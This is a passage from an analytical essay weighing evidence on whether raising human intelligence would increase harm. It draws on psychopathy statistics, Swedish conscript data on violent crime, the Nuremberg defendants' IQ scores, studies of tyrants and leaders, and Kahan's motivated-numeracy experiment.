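The calculation assumes that intelligence and psychopathy both follow a bell curve, that the relationship between them is a straight line, and that a psychopath is anyone above a fixed point on the psychopathy scale. Michels found no sign of a curved relationship, but the data provide almost no evidence about people with an IQ above 145. The main estimate for psychopathy drew on 34,253 people, and a random sample of that size would contain about 46 people with an IQ that high. At a rate of 1.2%, the expected number of psychopaths among those 46 is about 0.5.

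It also assumes that everyone gains the same amount. If psychopathic parents were more eager than other parents to enhance their children, and passed on some of their traits, psychopaths would become more common at the top than the table suggests.

The most important assumption is that greater intelligence leaves psychopathy unchanged. Suppose instead that the whole correlation of −0.07 exists because intelligence reduces psychopathy. A gain of 30 points would then move everyone down the psychopathy scale by 0.14 standard deviations. The rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.83%, leaving the country with 83,000 psychopaths instead of 120,000. But the total harm would still rise if the remaining psychopaths became more than about 45% better at harming people and their victims became no better at resisting.

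### Whether intelligence makes a psychopath more dangerous

If greater intelligence multiplies the effects of a harmful disposition, more intelligent psychopaths should do more harm. Studies have produced conflicting results. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues describe one study in which more intelligent psychopaths committed more violence and another in which intelligence made no difference to their offending. *Psychopathy: Relations with Three Conceptions of Intelligence* (2016), a study of undergraduates, found some support for the opposite idea, that intelligence makes people with strong psychopathic traits less likely to behave antisocially. In *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence* (2024), Kim, Xu and Neumann also call the evidence mixed on whether psychopathy combined with a low IQ raises the risk of violence.

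Counting violent offences may be the wrong way to test the claim. A clever man without a conscience may decide that fraud pays better than robbery and is less likely to put him in prison. His intelligence would reduce the number of violent crimes he commits while increasing the harm he does. Studies of convicted offenders also leave out anyone clever enough to avoid getting caught.

Michels found no convincing evidence that people with dark traits are good at manipulating others. Many may try and fail because they lack the skill. If so, greater intelligence could make them more dangerous than they are now, unless it also made other people harder to fool.

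### Violent crime among Swedish brothers

The evidence about ordinary violence is much better. Until 2007, Sweden required young men to report for conscription at about 18, when they took an intelligence test. It also keeps a national register of criminal convictions. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the test results to the conviction records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975.

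The test used a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among the brothers whom Frisell and colleagues studied in detail, men with no conviction for violence averaged 5.2 and men with at least one averaged 3.8, a difference equivalent to about 10 IQ points. The conviction rate fell steadily across the whole range of scores, including the highest.

A harsh childhood could account for this pattern, since it might both lower a boy's test score and make him violent. Researchers can adjust for such common causes, called confounders, only if they have measured them, and official records contain little about how parents treat their children. Adjusting for family income, town size and whether the mother was single barely changed the Swedish result.

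Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers. Brothers who grow up together share their parents, home and much of their upbringing, so these can't explain why one of them has a lower score and a conviction. If the link between intelligence and violence came entirely from what brothers share, it should disappear in this comparison.

The link between lower intelligence scores and criminal convictions was weaker when brothers were compared with each other, and it weakened further the more of their background they shared, but it did not disappear. In the statistical model, a more negative coefficient means that the risk of a conviction falls more steeply as scores rise. The coefficient was −0.19 for men in general, −0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 between half-brothers who grew up together, and −0.10 between full brothers.

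These coefficients can be used to estimate how a gain of 30 IQ points, or four points on the Swedish scale, might change a man's chance of a conviction if it started at 6%, which is close to the average for full brothers. If the whole link were causal, his chance would fall to about 1%. If only the part that remains when full brothers are compared were causal, it would fall to about 2.5%. If none of the link were causal, his chance would stay at 6%.

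The brother comparison probably overstates the role of the family, because test errors matter more when the people being compared have similar scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that even without confounding, the coefficient between full brothers would have fallen to about −0.17 if the test was 90% reliable, or −0.14 if it was 80% reliable. The actual coefficient, −0.10, is 60 to 70% of these values, so most of the link seems to remain.

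Some links with crime disappear when siblings are compared. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, which followed more than 650,000 people in Finland, found that each additional $15,000 of family income at age 15 was associated with a 23% lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. The link vanished when the researchers compared siblings whose family had different incomes when each was 15. Something else about richer families seems to have been responsible. The Swedish result is more impressive because the link remained when siblings were compared.

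But brothers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their upbringing. Full brothers share only about half of the genetic variants on which people differ, and *Post-traumatic stress disorder and the risk of violent crime conviction in Sweden* cites twin studies that attribute 50 to 60% of the variation in violent crime to genetic differences. One brother might inherit variants that make him both less intelligent and more impulsive. He might also have suffered a head injury or fallen in with violent friends.

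Criminal behavior could also lead to lower test scores, rather than the reverse. The men took the test at about 18, but Swedish courts can convict people from the age of 15, so some of the men had already committed violent crimes. A boy who is often in trouble may miss school and learn less, or may put little effort into an army test.

The link between lower intelligence and crime does not depend entirely on clever offenders escaping conviction, because less intelligent people also report committing more offences when researchers ask them directly. If clever people were just as violent as others, the police and courts would have to catch them only about one-sixth as often to produce the difference between 6% and 1%. This is hard to believe of assault, where the victim can often identify the attacker. Escaping conviction could more plausibly explain a difference in convictions for a crime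 like embezzlement, where the victim may not know that anything is missing.

### Crimes of very intelligent people

Hardly anyone has studied crime among people with very high IQs. For *Criminal Genius* (2016), Oleson asked 465 of them, with an average IQ of 148.7, whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. He compared their answers with those of 756 people whose average IQ was 115.4. To his surprise, the high-IQ group was more likely to have committed offences and had committed them more often.

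This seems to contradict the Swedish findings and the usual finding, which Oleson's book takes as its starting point, that offenders score 8 to 10 points below other people. Part of the explanation is that Frisell and colleagues studied convictions for violence, while Oleson's list included drug offences, traffic offences and professional misconduct. People do many of these things at university or in an office without anyone calling the police.

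In Oleson's trend line, the share of people who had committed at least one white-collar offence rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10 IQ points, from around half at the bottom of his IQ range to more than three-quarters at the top. But he counted offences as different as copying copyrighted material and illegally manipulating financial accounts, so we can infer little about serious fraud from the trend.

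According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society more selective than Mensa, and the rest came from elite colleges or prison. People who join such a society may differ from equally clever people who don't, and including prisoners raises the group's crime rate. The comparison group's IQ was also a standard deviation above average. For some people, Oleson had no test result and estimated IQ from education or occupation. He collected the high-IQ group's answers in 1997 and the comparison group's in 2004.

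People may also lie on an anonymous questionnaire, by concealing an assault or boasting about a crime that never happened. If very intelligent people were more candid than others, or remembered more of their minor offences, they would seem more criminal by comparison than they were. The study is good evidence that very intelligent people break the law, but weak evidence that they do so more than others.

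Oleson's results are still a reason not to treat violence as a measure of all harm. Financial crime requires skill and access to other people's money. Intelligence improves the skill and helps people get jobs in which others trust them with money. A man with enhanced intelligence might be less likely to rob someone in the street but more likely to have a job that lets him steal from a pension fund. A dishonest fund manager can steal far more than a mugger, so the total amount stolen could rise even if the number of crimes fell.

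### From differences between people to the effects of enhancement

Even if the difference in violence between Swedish brothers came entirely from intelligence, raising everyone's intelligence might not reduce violence by the same amount. The researchers standardised scores within each year's conscripts, so a score shows how a man compared with others tested that year. If low scorers become violent because they fall behind at school and lose jobs to better-qualified people, a rise for everyone would change little, since somebody would still be at the bottom. If they become violent because they don't think ahead, a rise for everyone could reduce violence. The brother comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the less intelligent brother would be more likely to be violent in either case. It is therefore a better guide to the effect of enhancing one boy than to the effect of enhancing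 everyone.

The same distinction applies to financial crime. Clever people may commit more of it because they get the jobs that make it possible. Enhancing everybody would not create many more of those jobs, since each company would still have one finance director.

The method of enhancement matters too. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that some genes may both increase psychopathic tendencies and lower intelligence. If so, parents who chose embryos for high intelligence would also be selecting very slightly against psychopathy, even if intelligence itself had no effect on it. A drug that improved memory in adults would bring no such benefit. But if the link between intelligence and a manipulative manner is partly genetic, embryo selection could also lead to slightly more manipulative children.

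The direct way to test whether intelligence affects crime would be to raise the intelligence of randomly chosen people and see how they behaved. Studying people who stayed in school longer is an imperfect substitute. Extra schooling seems to raise test scores modestly, but it also keeps teenagers occupied and qualifies them for better jobs, so less crime among these people would not show that intelligence was the reason.

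A real trial would need about 23,000 people, half of them enhanced, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in psychopathy from 1.2% to 0.83%. About 1,000 men would be enough to detect a fall in violent convictions from 6% to 2.5%. But the Swedish records cover men until they were at least 33, so a trial that enhanced embryos would take more than three decades to produce a comparable result.

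## Hitler, Stalin, Mao and the defendants at Nuremberg

People who have to decide about enhancement soon can't wait three decades for a trial of it, so both sides argue from history. Most of history's worst criminals left no record of how intelligent they were, but the Nuremberg defendants are the one exception. In 1945 Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist, gave an intelligence test to the 21 senior Nazis imprisoned there for their trial. Their average IQ was 128, which about one person in 32 would exceed.

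### What Gilbert measured

Famous Trials, an American website of trial records, gives each man's score and sentence.

| Outcome of the trial | Defendants and their scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Death sentence | Seyss-Inquart 141, Göring 138, Frank 130, Keitel 129, Ribbentrop 129, Jodl 127, Rosenberg 127, Frick 124, Sauckel 118, Kaltenbrunner 113, Streicher 106 | 126 |
| Prison | Dönitz 138, Raeder 134, Schirach 130, Speer 128, Neurath 125, Funk 124, Hess 120 | 128 |
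| Acquittal | Schacht 143, Papen 134, Fritzsche 130 | 136 |

The condemned men have the lowest average score, whereas they should have the highest if cleverer Nazis did more harm than duller ones. But only three men were acquitted, too few for a reliable comparison, and the condemned would average 128 without Julius Streicher, who edited an antisemitic newspaper. Sentences are also an imperfect measure of harm, because the judges were deciding legal guilt and clever men may be better at defending themselves. Still, Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who ran the security apparatus at the centre of the genocide from 1943, had the second-lowest score. Hjalmar Schacht, who had the highest, organised the economy for war and later spent ten months in a concentration camp because the regime suspected him of plotting against Hitler.

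*At the Nuremberg trials several Nazi leaders achieved genius-level scores* (Blazeski, 2016) reports that the examiners used the Wechsler-Bellevue, an American test that they adapted and gave in German. It classed scores of 128 or more as "very superior". The article's title overstates the results, since only two of the men scored above 140.

The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind* describes the defendants in solitary cells where the light never went out and a guard watched each of them through a hole in the door. They were bored and glad of the company. Gilbert, who tested them, spoke German but had trained as a social psychologist and had little experience of diagnostic testing. In Najafi and Zillmer's *Bats and Dancing Bears*, an interview, the neuropsychologist Eric Zillmer says that the defendants competed with each other and asked to try again when they got something wrong. If Gilbert sometimes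 let them try again, their scores are too high. Göring was delighted with his 138 until he learned that Schacht and Seyss-Inquart had scored higher, and then he called the test unreliable.

He had a point, but for a different reason. The test compared the defendants with the Americans its designer had sampled, and nobody knows how valid that comparison was for Germans. Scores also allow for age, so Schacht's 143 means that he did very well for a man in his late sixties, and he might not have beaten a man of 30 with the same score. Rudolf Hess claimed for part of his imprisonment to have lost his memory and later told the court that he had been pretending. A medical report to the tribunal, reproduced by PHDN, a French website on Holocaust history, judged his intelligence normal and in some respects above average, which is roughly consistent with his 120. None of these problems is likely to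 have raised an average group's mean to 128.

It is more useful to compare the defendants with other people in such jobs. Nobody tested Churchill's cabinet, but in 1945 the psychologists Thomas and Margaret Harrell published the scores of American servicemen by civilian occupation, and the accountants and lawyers averaged the equivalent of about 121. These were enlisted men, many of them young, so a group of ministers, admirals and bank presidents might well have averaged several points more. The Nuremberg average is roughly what we would expect of people who reached high office in a modern state, whatever the state was doing. Gilbert likewise remarked that successful men in any field, including crime, are usually above average in intelligence.

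The 21 defendants were not the people most responsible, either. Göring complained that the four real conspirators were missing: Hitler, Himmler, Bormann and Goebbels. Hans Fritzsche, a radio commentator who ran one of twelve departments in Goebbels's ministry, was tried partly because the Russians had captured him.

### The search for a Nazi personality

Gilbert and the prison psychiatrist, Douglas Kelley, also gave the men the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. No court had asked for the test, but the two hoped it would reveal the kind of mind that commits such crimes. That would have explained the men's disposition, as the IQ test seemed to establish their ability.

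Zillmer, Archer and Castino, in *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals*, rescored the Nazis' Rorschach answers by modern methods and concluded that no single mental disorder described the group. Jewish Currents describes another exercise in which experts who did not know whose answers they were reading could not tell the Nazis' from those of clergymen. These results depend partly on the inkblot test, which may be missing a real difference between the groups.

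Writers who look for abnormality can usually find some. Mosaic's *Putting the Third Reich on the Couch* (2016) quotes a reviewer's complaint that the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale built his book about the Nuremberg defendants on the four strangest of them, when most had "lied and dodged their way through the trial in perfectly ordinary fashion." This approach indirectly selects on the outcome, because the writer starts with men already chosen for their crimes and then keeps only the ones who seem mad.

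Kelley came to believe that the defendants were ambitious, egocentric people who had been given an opportunity. He wrote that men like Göring could be found anywhere in America "behind big desks deciding big affairs". In terms of the formula at the start of this account, he was emphasizing opportunity. His months of interviews with the defendants are some evidence for his view, but he could not measure how many American executives would have behaved as Göring did.

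### Graduates among the killers

Test scores exist for only a few Nazis, but historians know where thousands of them went to school. The Einsatzgruppen were units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941 and, with the help of other units, shot more than a million people, most of them Jews. Three of their first four commanders held doctorates, according to the historian Christopher Browning in *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), and one of the three, Otto Rasch, held two. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 9* lists the 24 men American prosecutors charged after the war, including Otto Ohlendorf, an economist; Franz Six, a university professor; and Ernst Biberstein, a former Protestant pastor.

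In January 1942, fifteen officials met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Mark Roseman writes in *The Villa, the Lake, the Meeting* (2002) that two-thirds of them had university degrees and more than half held doctorates, mostly in law. But Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the meeting, was a dismissed naval officer without a degree, and Adolf Eichmann, who wrote the minutes, had not finished school.

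The largest count comes from Michael Wildt's *An Uncompromising Generation*, which studied 221 leading men in the Reich Security Main Office. The office combined the secret police with the SS intelligence service and directed much of the genocide. About two-thirds of the men had completed a degree and about a third had a doctorate, at a time when only a few percent of Germans went to university.

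These figures, like the Nuremberg scores, are easy to misread. A law degree was the usual way into the higher German civil service, so an office full of lawyers mostly shows that it recruited like other offices. University places also went largely to the sons of families who could pay for them. A degree is also only a rough sign of intelligence. Kaltenbrunner, for example, had a doctorate in law and scored 113 at Nuremberg.

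Critics of enhancement need to know what share of educated Germans took part in Nazi crimes, compared with other Germans. Student politics and party membership give some clues. Nazi students won control of the national students' union in 1931, a year and a half before Hitler came to power. About 45% of German doctors eventually joined the party, compared with roughly one in ten Germans. Joining the party is not the same as committing murder, and doctors could join to protect their careers or to gain the jobs of dismissed Jewish colleagues. But the high membership rate among doctors makes it hard to believe that education gave people much protection against Nazism.

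A count of doctorates among the killers leaves out the regime's opponents, some of whom were also educated. The students of the White Rose group in Munich died for distributing leaflets, along with Kurt Huber, a professor who had helped them. Georg Elser, who came closest to killing Hitler before the war turned against Germany, was a carpenter. He spent more than thirty nights hollowing out a pillar in a beer hall to hide a bomb.

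### What their ability was used for

Educated men took part in the killing, but only how they used their ability can show whether it made the killing worse.

Much of the work behind the Nazi crimes was coordination. The ministries represented at Wannsee were rivals, and each could have obstructed the others. Heydrich got them to accept his authority over the deportations in about an hour and a half. The railways then carried people to the death camps under their normal commercial rules, charging the SS the one-way third-class fare, with a reduced rate for children. Albert Speer's ministry estimated how many forced labourers the armaments factories needed, and Fritz Sauckel's organisation rounded them up, about five million in all. All of this depended on people who could plan, keep records and rely on one another to do their part.

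The officials cooperated with each other in the way Proto and colleagues saw among their higher-scoring students, but the people on the trains had no way to retaliate. An enhancement that helped officials keep their agreements would make things worse for the victims of any state that was persecuting people.

This kind of skill could do harm even without hatred. Jacob Lentz, a Dutch civil servant who took great pride in his population register, designed an identity card for the Netherlands that was harder to forge than the German one. His main fault was doing his job too well for the German occupiers, who used the register and the card to find people. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the gap, including geography and the type of occupation government, and nobody can say how much Lentz contributed.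 But a less conscientious official would probably have saved lives. Of everything in the Nazi record, Lentz's case best supports the force-multiplier claim.

Fraud and forgery also take ability, and in the Netherlands the forgers were in the resistance. If everyone there had been cleverer, the resistance would have forged better cards.

### The policemen of Battalion 101

Much of the killing needed hardly any of this. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) draws on postwar interrogations of 210 members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 men from Hamburg. Most were too old for the army. About 63% of the rank and file were working class, and few had more than a basic education. The men had formed their ideas of right and wrong before 1933.

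In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. He wept, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Some others slipped away or asked to stop once the shooting had begun, but the rest carried on, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day. By the end of 1943 it had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 people and had put at least 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

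Browning explains this mainly by conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to look weak in front of comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who worked from many of the same interrogations, argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews that was common in Germany. Neither historian attributes the killings to the policemen's high or low intelligence.

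One officer, Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, refused from the start to take part in shooting unarmed people. He later said that he owned a successful business and did not care about promotion, while the company commanders were young career policemen who wanted to advance. He added that dealing with foreigners had given him a better understanding of things. The first reason concerns his position, which greater intelligence would not provide. The second describes the kind of understanding that defenders of enhancement hope for, although his came from travel and trade. He gave both reasons to investigators twenty years later, when he was explaining his own conduct.

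The planners and the shooters depended on each other. The planners' skill made it possible to find, move and kill people across a continent, but carrying out a massacre does not require high intelligence. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many with machetes. They too had educated organisers. If greater ability enlarges atrocities, it probably does so through the organisers. Because organisers are few, enhancing even a small part of a population could matter.

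### Whether the tyrants were malevolent

Göring and Kaltenbrunner served Hitler, whom others had put in power, and much of the argument about history concerns leaders like him. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, 2020) argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had a rare combination of malevolence and the self-control and political skill to hide it and get to the top. The paper defines malevolence as high levels of the dark triad traits plus sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. A violent man who can't plan tends to end up in prison. Althaus and Baumann worry most about the strategic kind, whose ability and disposition multiply each other, as in the formula.

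Althaus and Baumann draw a more limited conclusion about enhancement than Persson and Savulescu do. They think that if people ever use genetics to produce highly intelligent children, it could be especially important to select against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies in those children, while taking great care about side effects.

The evidence is mostly biographical, and more biography can't remove the effect of hindsight. Everyone who describes Stalin's youth knows what he did later, so a cold remark that would mean nothing in the life of a retired schoolteacher becomes a sign of things to come. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they have not examined, and the dead can't be examined. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a secret profile of Hitler for American intelligence. He correctly predicted that Hitler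 would probably kill himself, but he also diagnosed sexual perversions and a messiah complex on evidence that few historians would accept today. Biographers can establish only conduct. Stalin signed lists of people to be shot. He also took trouble to seem modest, in private and in public, and Althaus believes that both he and Mao rose partly because their rivals underestimated them.

A reader of the essay doubted that sadism mattered much, because open cruelty provokes opposition and Hitler, Stalin and Mao might have killed just as many people if they had only been callous. Althaus largely agreed, and said narcissism and Machiavellianism were probably more pronounced than sadism in Hitler and Stalin. That makes the theory more plausible but less distinctive, since many successful politicians are vain and calculating.

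The same discussion noted that people who would avoid a boastful, manipulative neighbour often admire those traits in a leader. Althaus suggested that parties may therefore face a dilemma. If such leaders really are better at inspiring supporters and seizing opportunities, a party that refuses to have them will lose to one that doesn't. This is a collective action problem like the unpaved lane, with parties in place of households. More intelligent party members might see that every party would be better off with decent leaders and agree to rules that keep the worst people out, or they might see that their own side would win with a ruthless leader.

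### Whether ideology mattered more

The main rival explanation is that these rulers' beliefs did more damage than their personalities. Hitler thought Jews were the mortal enemy of the German nation, and Stalin and Mao thought history had condemned whole classes of people. Someone who sincerely holds such a belief can take part in mass killing without enjoying cruelty. Wildt's account of the Security Main Office tends to support this explanation, since many of its men had been nationalist activists as students and joined an institution that set no limits on how they could act on their convictions.

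Althaus has since moved some of his attention to what he calls ideological fanaticism. Its signs include absolute certainty, a ban on questioning, hatred of outsiders, who are seen as evil, and a readiness for violence, justified by the promise of a perfect future. He thinks fanaticism and malevolence are hard to separate because malevolent people often lead fanatical movements. Fanaticism could also be much more common than sadism. In his pilot survey, 22% of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that people should create hell to punish sinners if it didn't already exist. Answers to a hypothetical question in a pilot survey are weak evidence of what people would do, but they suggest that people without unusual personalities can approve of extreme cruelty if they think the victims deserve it.

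Some of the facts about Hitler fit both accounts. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power supply, which would have left the surviving Germans destitute. The order looks like pure spite towards the people he claimed to serve, but it was also consistent with his constant teaching that the weaker nation deserves to perish.

Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 is closer to a test, because it removed the man and left the ideology in place. Within three weeks his successors had announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. Mass executions on the scale of the 1930s never returned, although the same party ruled in the name of the same doctrine for another 38 years. This is fairly good evidence that Stalin himself mattered a great deal. It is weaker evidence that malevolence alone explains the terror, since Lavrenty Beria, his former police chief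 and a rapist, was behind the amnesty and stood to gain from popularity. Stalin's successors also had a selfish reason to end the terror, which had killed many people in positions like theirs, so even Kant's devils might have ended it.

The difference affects what enhancement could achieve. If the problem is a taste for cruelty, there is little reason to expect a higher IQ to remove it. If it is ideology, Harris's point about racism applies, because better reasoning might have exposed the false beliefs behind Nazism. But high IQs did not prevent two of the defendants from adopting such beliefs. Alfred Rosenberg, who scored 127, was the party's racial philosopher, and Baldur von Schirach, who scored 130, told Gilbert that an American book, *The International Jew*, had made him an antisemite at 17.

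### How intelligent the rulers were

A commenter in the exchange about superbabies dismissed the link between intelligence and power, arguing that Hitler was no genius. Nobody tested the intelligence of Hitler, Stalin or Mao, so any judgment of it rests on what they are known to have done.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao were probably all of above-average intelligence, Stalin perhaps well above. Hitler left school at 16 without a final certificate, and the Vienna academy of art turned him down twice, but he had a formidable memory for the details of weapons. Stalin did well enough at a church school in Georgia to win a place at a seminary, and as ruler he owned some 20,000 books, many with his notes in the margins. Mao trained as a teacher and wrote poetry that Chinese readers still admire. Pol Pot, under whose rule about a fifth to a quarter of Cambodians died, failed his examinations in Paris and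 lost his scholarship. Khieu Samphan, his head of state, had a French doctorate in economics.

Intelligence explains only a minor part of Hitler's rise, even on a generous guess at his IQ. Germany had about 45 million voters in 1933. If his IQ was 130, about a million of them were at least as intelligent as he was. He differed from them in his gift for speaking, his fanaticism and his luck, especially the economic collapse after 1929.

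He also needed the help of people who should have known better. Franz von Papen persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, confident that conservative ministers could control him. Schacht also supported the appointment. Papen scored 134 and Schacht 143, which put them among the cleverest defendants at Nuremberg. Their ambition and their contempt for Hitler as an uneducated upstart seem to have kept them from resisting him, though a would-be dictator is supposed to meet more resistance when the people around him are highly intelligent.

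Göring was also cynical about ordinary people's resistance to war. He told Gilbert that leaders can take any country to war by telling the people that they are under attack and calling pacifists unpatriotic, and that this works in democracies and dictatorships alike (*Nuremberg Diary*, 1947). This was a convenient view for a man on trial for starting a war. But it could hold even if the public were intelligent, because a citizen who can't check whether an attack is real has some reason to believe the government.

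Greater intelligence would not necessarily have corrected the rulers' mistakes either. Mao's Great Leap Forward, the forced drive to industrialise that began in 1958, caused a famine that most estimates say killed between 15 and 45 million people. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. A more intelligent Mao might have suspected the figures sooner, but because he punished people who brought bad news, more intelligent officials might only have falsified the figures more convincingly.

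### Leaders who are missing from the list

A list of tyrants can't show whether intelligence makes people more harmful, because it includes only people who did harm. An equally selective list could include Abraham Lincoln, who taught himself law and patented a device for lifting boats; Nelson Mandela, a lawyer who studied his jailers' language in order to negotiate with them; and Manmohan Singh, an Oxford-trained economist who helped to dismantle India's system of industrial licences in 1991. These examples prove no more than the tyrants do, but they show how easily one can build a list to support either side.

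Dean Simonton (2006) did better by studying all 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. In *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, he estimated their IQs, though none of them had taken a test for the purpose. For eight, he had estimates that the psychologist Catharine Cox made in 1926 from accounts of what they could do when young. For most of the others, he had ratings of their "intellectual brilliance", based on descriptions in biographies, or ratings of how open they were to new ideas. He then predicted the missing ratings statistically, using data from presidents who had several kinds of rating.

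Historians tended to rate the performance of presidents with higher estimated IQs more highly. But the estimates are shaky. Simonton produced four for each president, and Bush's range from about 111 to about 139. A biographer who admires a president may also describe him as more brilliant, which would make IQ seem linked to performance even if it weren't.

The bigger difficulty is that the historians were rating greatness, which in this sense includes a good deal of killing. In Simonton's wider work, one of the best predictors of a president's reputation for greatness is the number of years he led the country in war. Woodrow Wilson, the only president with a PhD, usually ranks high, although his administration extended racial segregation in the federal civil service. John Quincy Adams, who has the highest estimated IQ, was an ineffective president. He did more good afterwards as a congressman,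 when he spent years fighting a rule that stopped the House from discussing petitions against slavery.

Two larger studies used education in place of intelligence, and neither measured cruelty. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) covered more than 1,000 national leaders and focused on those who died naturally or fell terminally ill in office, since such departures have little to do with how the economy was doing. It concluded that countries grow faster under more educated leaders. *What Good Is a College Degree?* (Carnes and Lupu, 2016) looked at a wider set of outcomes and found that leaders with degrees did no better than leaders without them.

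Hereditary monarchs are a useful comparison because they did not have to scheme their way to the throne. In 1906 Frederick Adams Woods graded several hundred members of European royal families for intellect and virtue, using descriptions in histories and biographical dictionaries. Those he graded higher for intellect also tended to get higher grades for virtue, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike confirmed the pattern when he reanalysed the grades in 1936. Woods took both grades from the same books, however, so a historian's general approval of a king could have raised both. The studies are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that more intelligent rulers tend to be less moral.

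Together with the Nuremberg scores and the doctorates, these comparisons firmly support the conclusion that high ability does not prevent people from organising mass murder. They don't show that ability makes people more likely to do it. There is better evidence that ability makes atrocities larger once they are under way, but it is limited because it comes from particular tasks such as registration and transport, and we can't observe how the same deportations would have gone with less able officials.

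Althaus and Baumann's theory might suggest that positions of power attract psychopaths. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) combined 92 samples of people in workplaces and similar settings, and found that psychopathic traits had a correlation of about 0.07 with becoming a leader and about −0.04 with being an effective one. The traits were more clearly linked with failing to inspire followers. Men with these traits did slightly better as leaders than other men, while women with them did worse.

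A correlation of 0.07 between psychopathy and becoming a leader matters more at the top than in the middle. Suppose that 1.2% of adults are psychopaths, as in the earlier calculation, and that both psychopathy and success in becoming a leader follow a bell curve. About 2.1% of the people who rise highest would be psychopaths if we count the top one in a thousand, and about 2.8% if we count the top one in a million. At that last rate, a country with 200 heads of government in its history would have had five or six psychopaths among them. But none of the 92 samples included anyone who rose by outliving rivals in a civil war or a purge, as Stalin and Mao did.

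## Whether better reasoners are more partisan

Harris thought that better reasoning would expose false beliefs such as those behind racism, but people can also use reasoning to protect a belief. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants, often without noticing. A football fan may keep watching replays of a foul until she finds an angle that clears her own player. In politics, people usually want the conclusion their group favours.

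A sports fan who is good at studying replays will more often find an angle that favors their team. If politics works the same way, smarter citizens would have better arguments for whatever their side already thought about crime or climate change, and enhancing intelligence would deepen political disagreement. Intelligence would then act as a force multiplier for partisan loyalty.

### The skin cream and the gun law

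The best-known evidence that better reasoners are more partisan comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and three psychologists (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The paper tested two explanations of why Americans disagree about facts that scientists can investigate. One is that many people can't understand the evidence, in which case better reasoners should be less divided. The other, Kahan's own, is that people protect their standing in their group, in which case better reasoners should be at least as divided, because they are better at finding support for what the group believes.

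In the spring of 2013, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, who answered nine word problems that measure numeracy, meaning the ability to reason with numbers and the habit of checking a first impression. In one standard problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On average, participants got 3.7 problems right, and about one in ten got seven or more.

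Some participants then read about an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes. They saw these numbers, which Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, used again when they repeated the experiment:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. Most people take one of two shortcuts. They compare the 223 users who got better with either the 75 users who got worse or the 107 non-users who got better. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works.

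But 298 patients used the cream and only 128 did not, so the right comparison is between the shares who got better. Of the users, 223 out of 298 (75%) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of the others, so the patients who used the cream did worse. A second version of the problem had the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the short cuts made the cream look harmful when it actually helped.

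The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a study of a gun law. The rows were now cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had seen crime fall and how many had seen it rise. The headings again came in both orders. The arithmetic was the same, but the answer now mattered politically, because liberals tend to think such bans reduce crime and conservatives tend to think they increase it.

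### What the better reasoners got right

The problem was hard, and 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the skin cream versions, about 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy were right, and liberals and conservatives did equally well. In the gun versions, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and politics made a large difference.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. Among the high scorers, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among the low scorers, the gap was 25 points. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so it could have been as small as 4. Only about 110 people scored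 seven or more, and presumably about half of them saw a gun table.

The model also gives the number of percentage points by which a high scorer was more likely to be right than a low scorer with the same politics:

| | Data showed that the ban increased crime | Data showed that the ban reduced crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 11 (±20) | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

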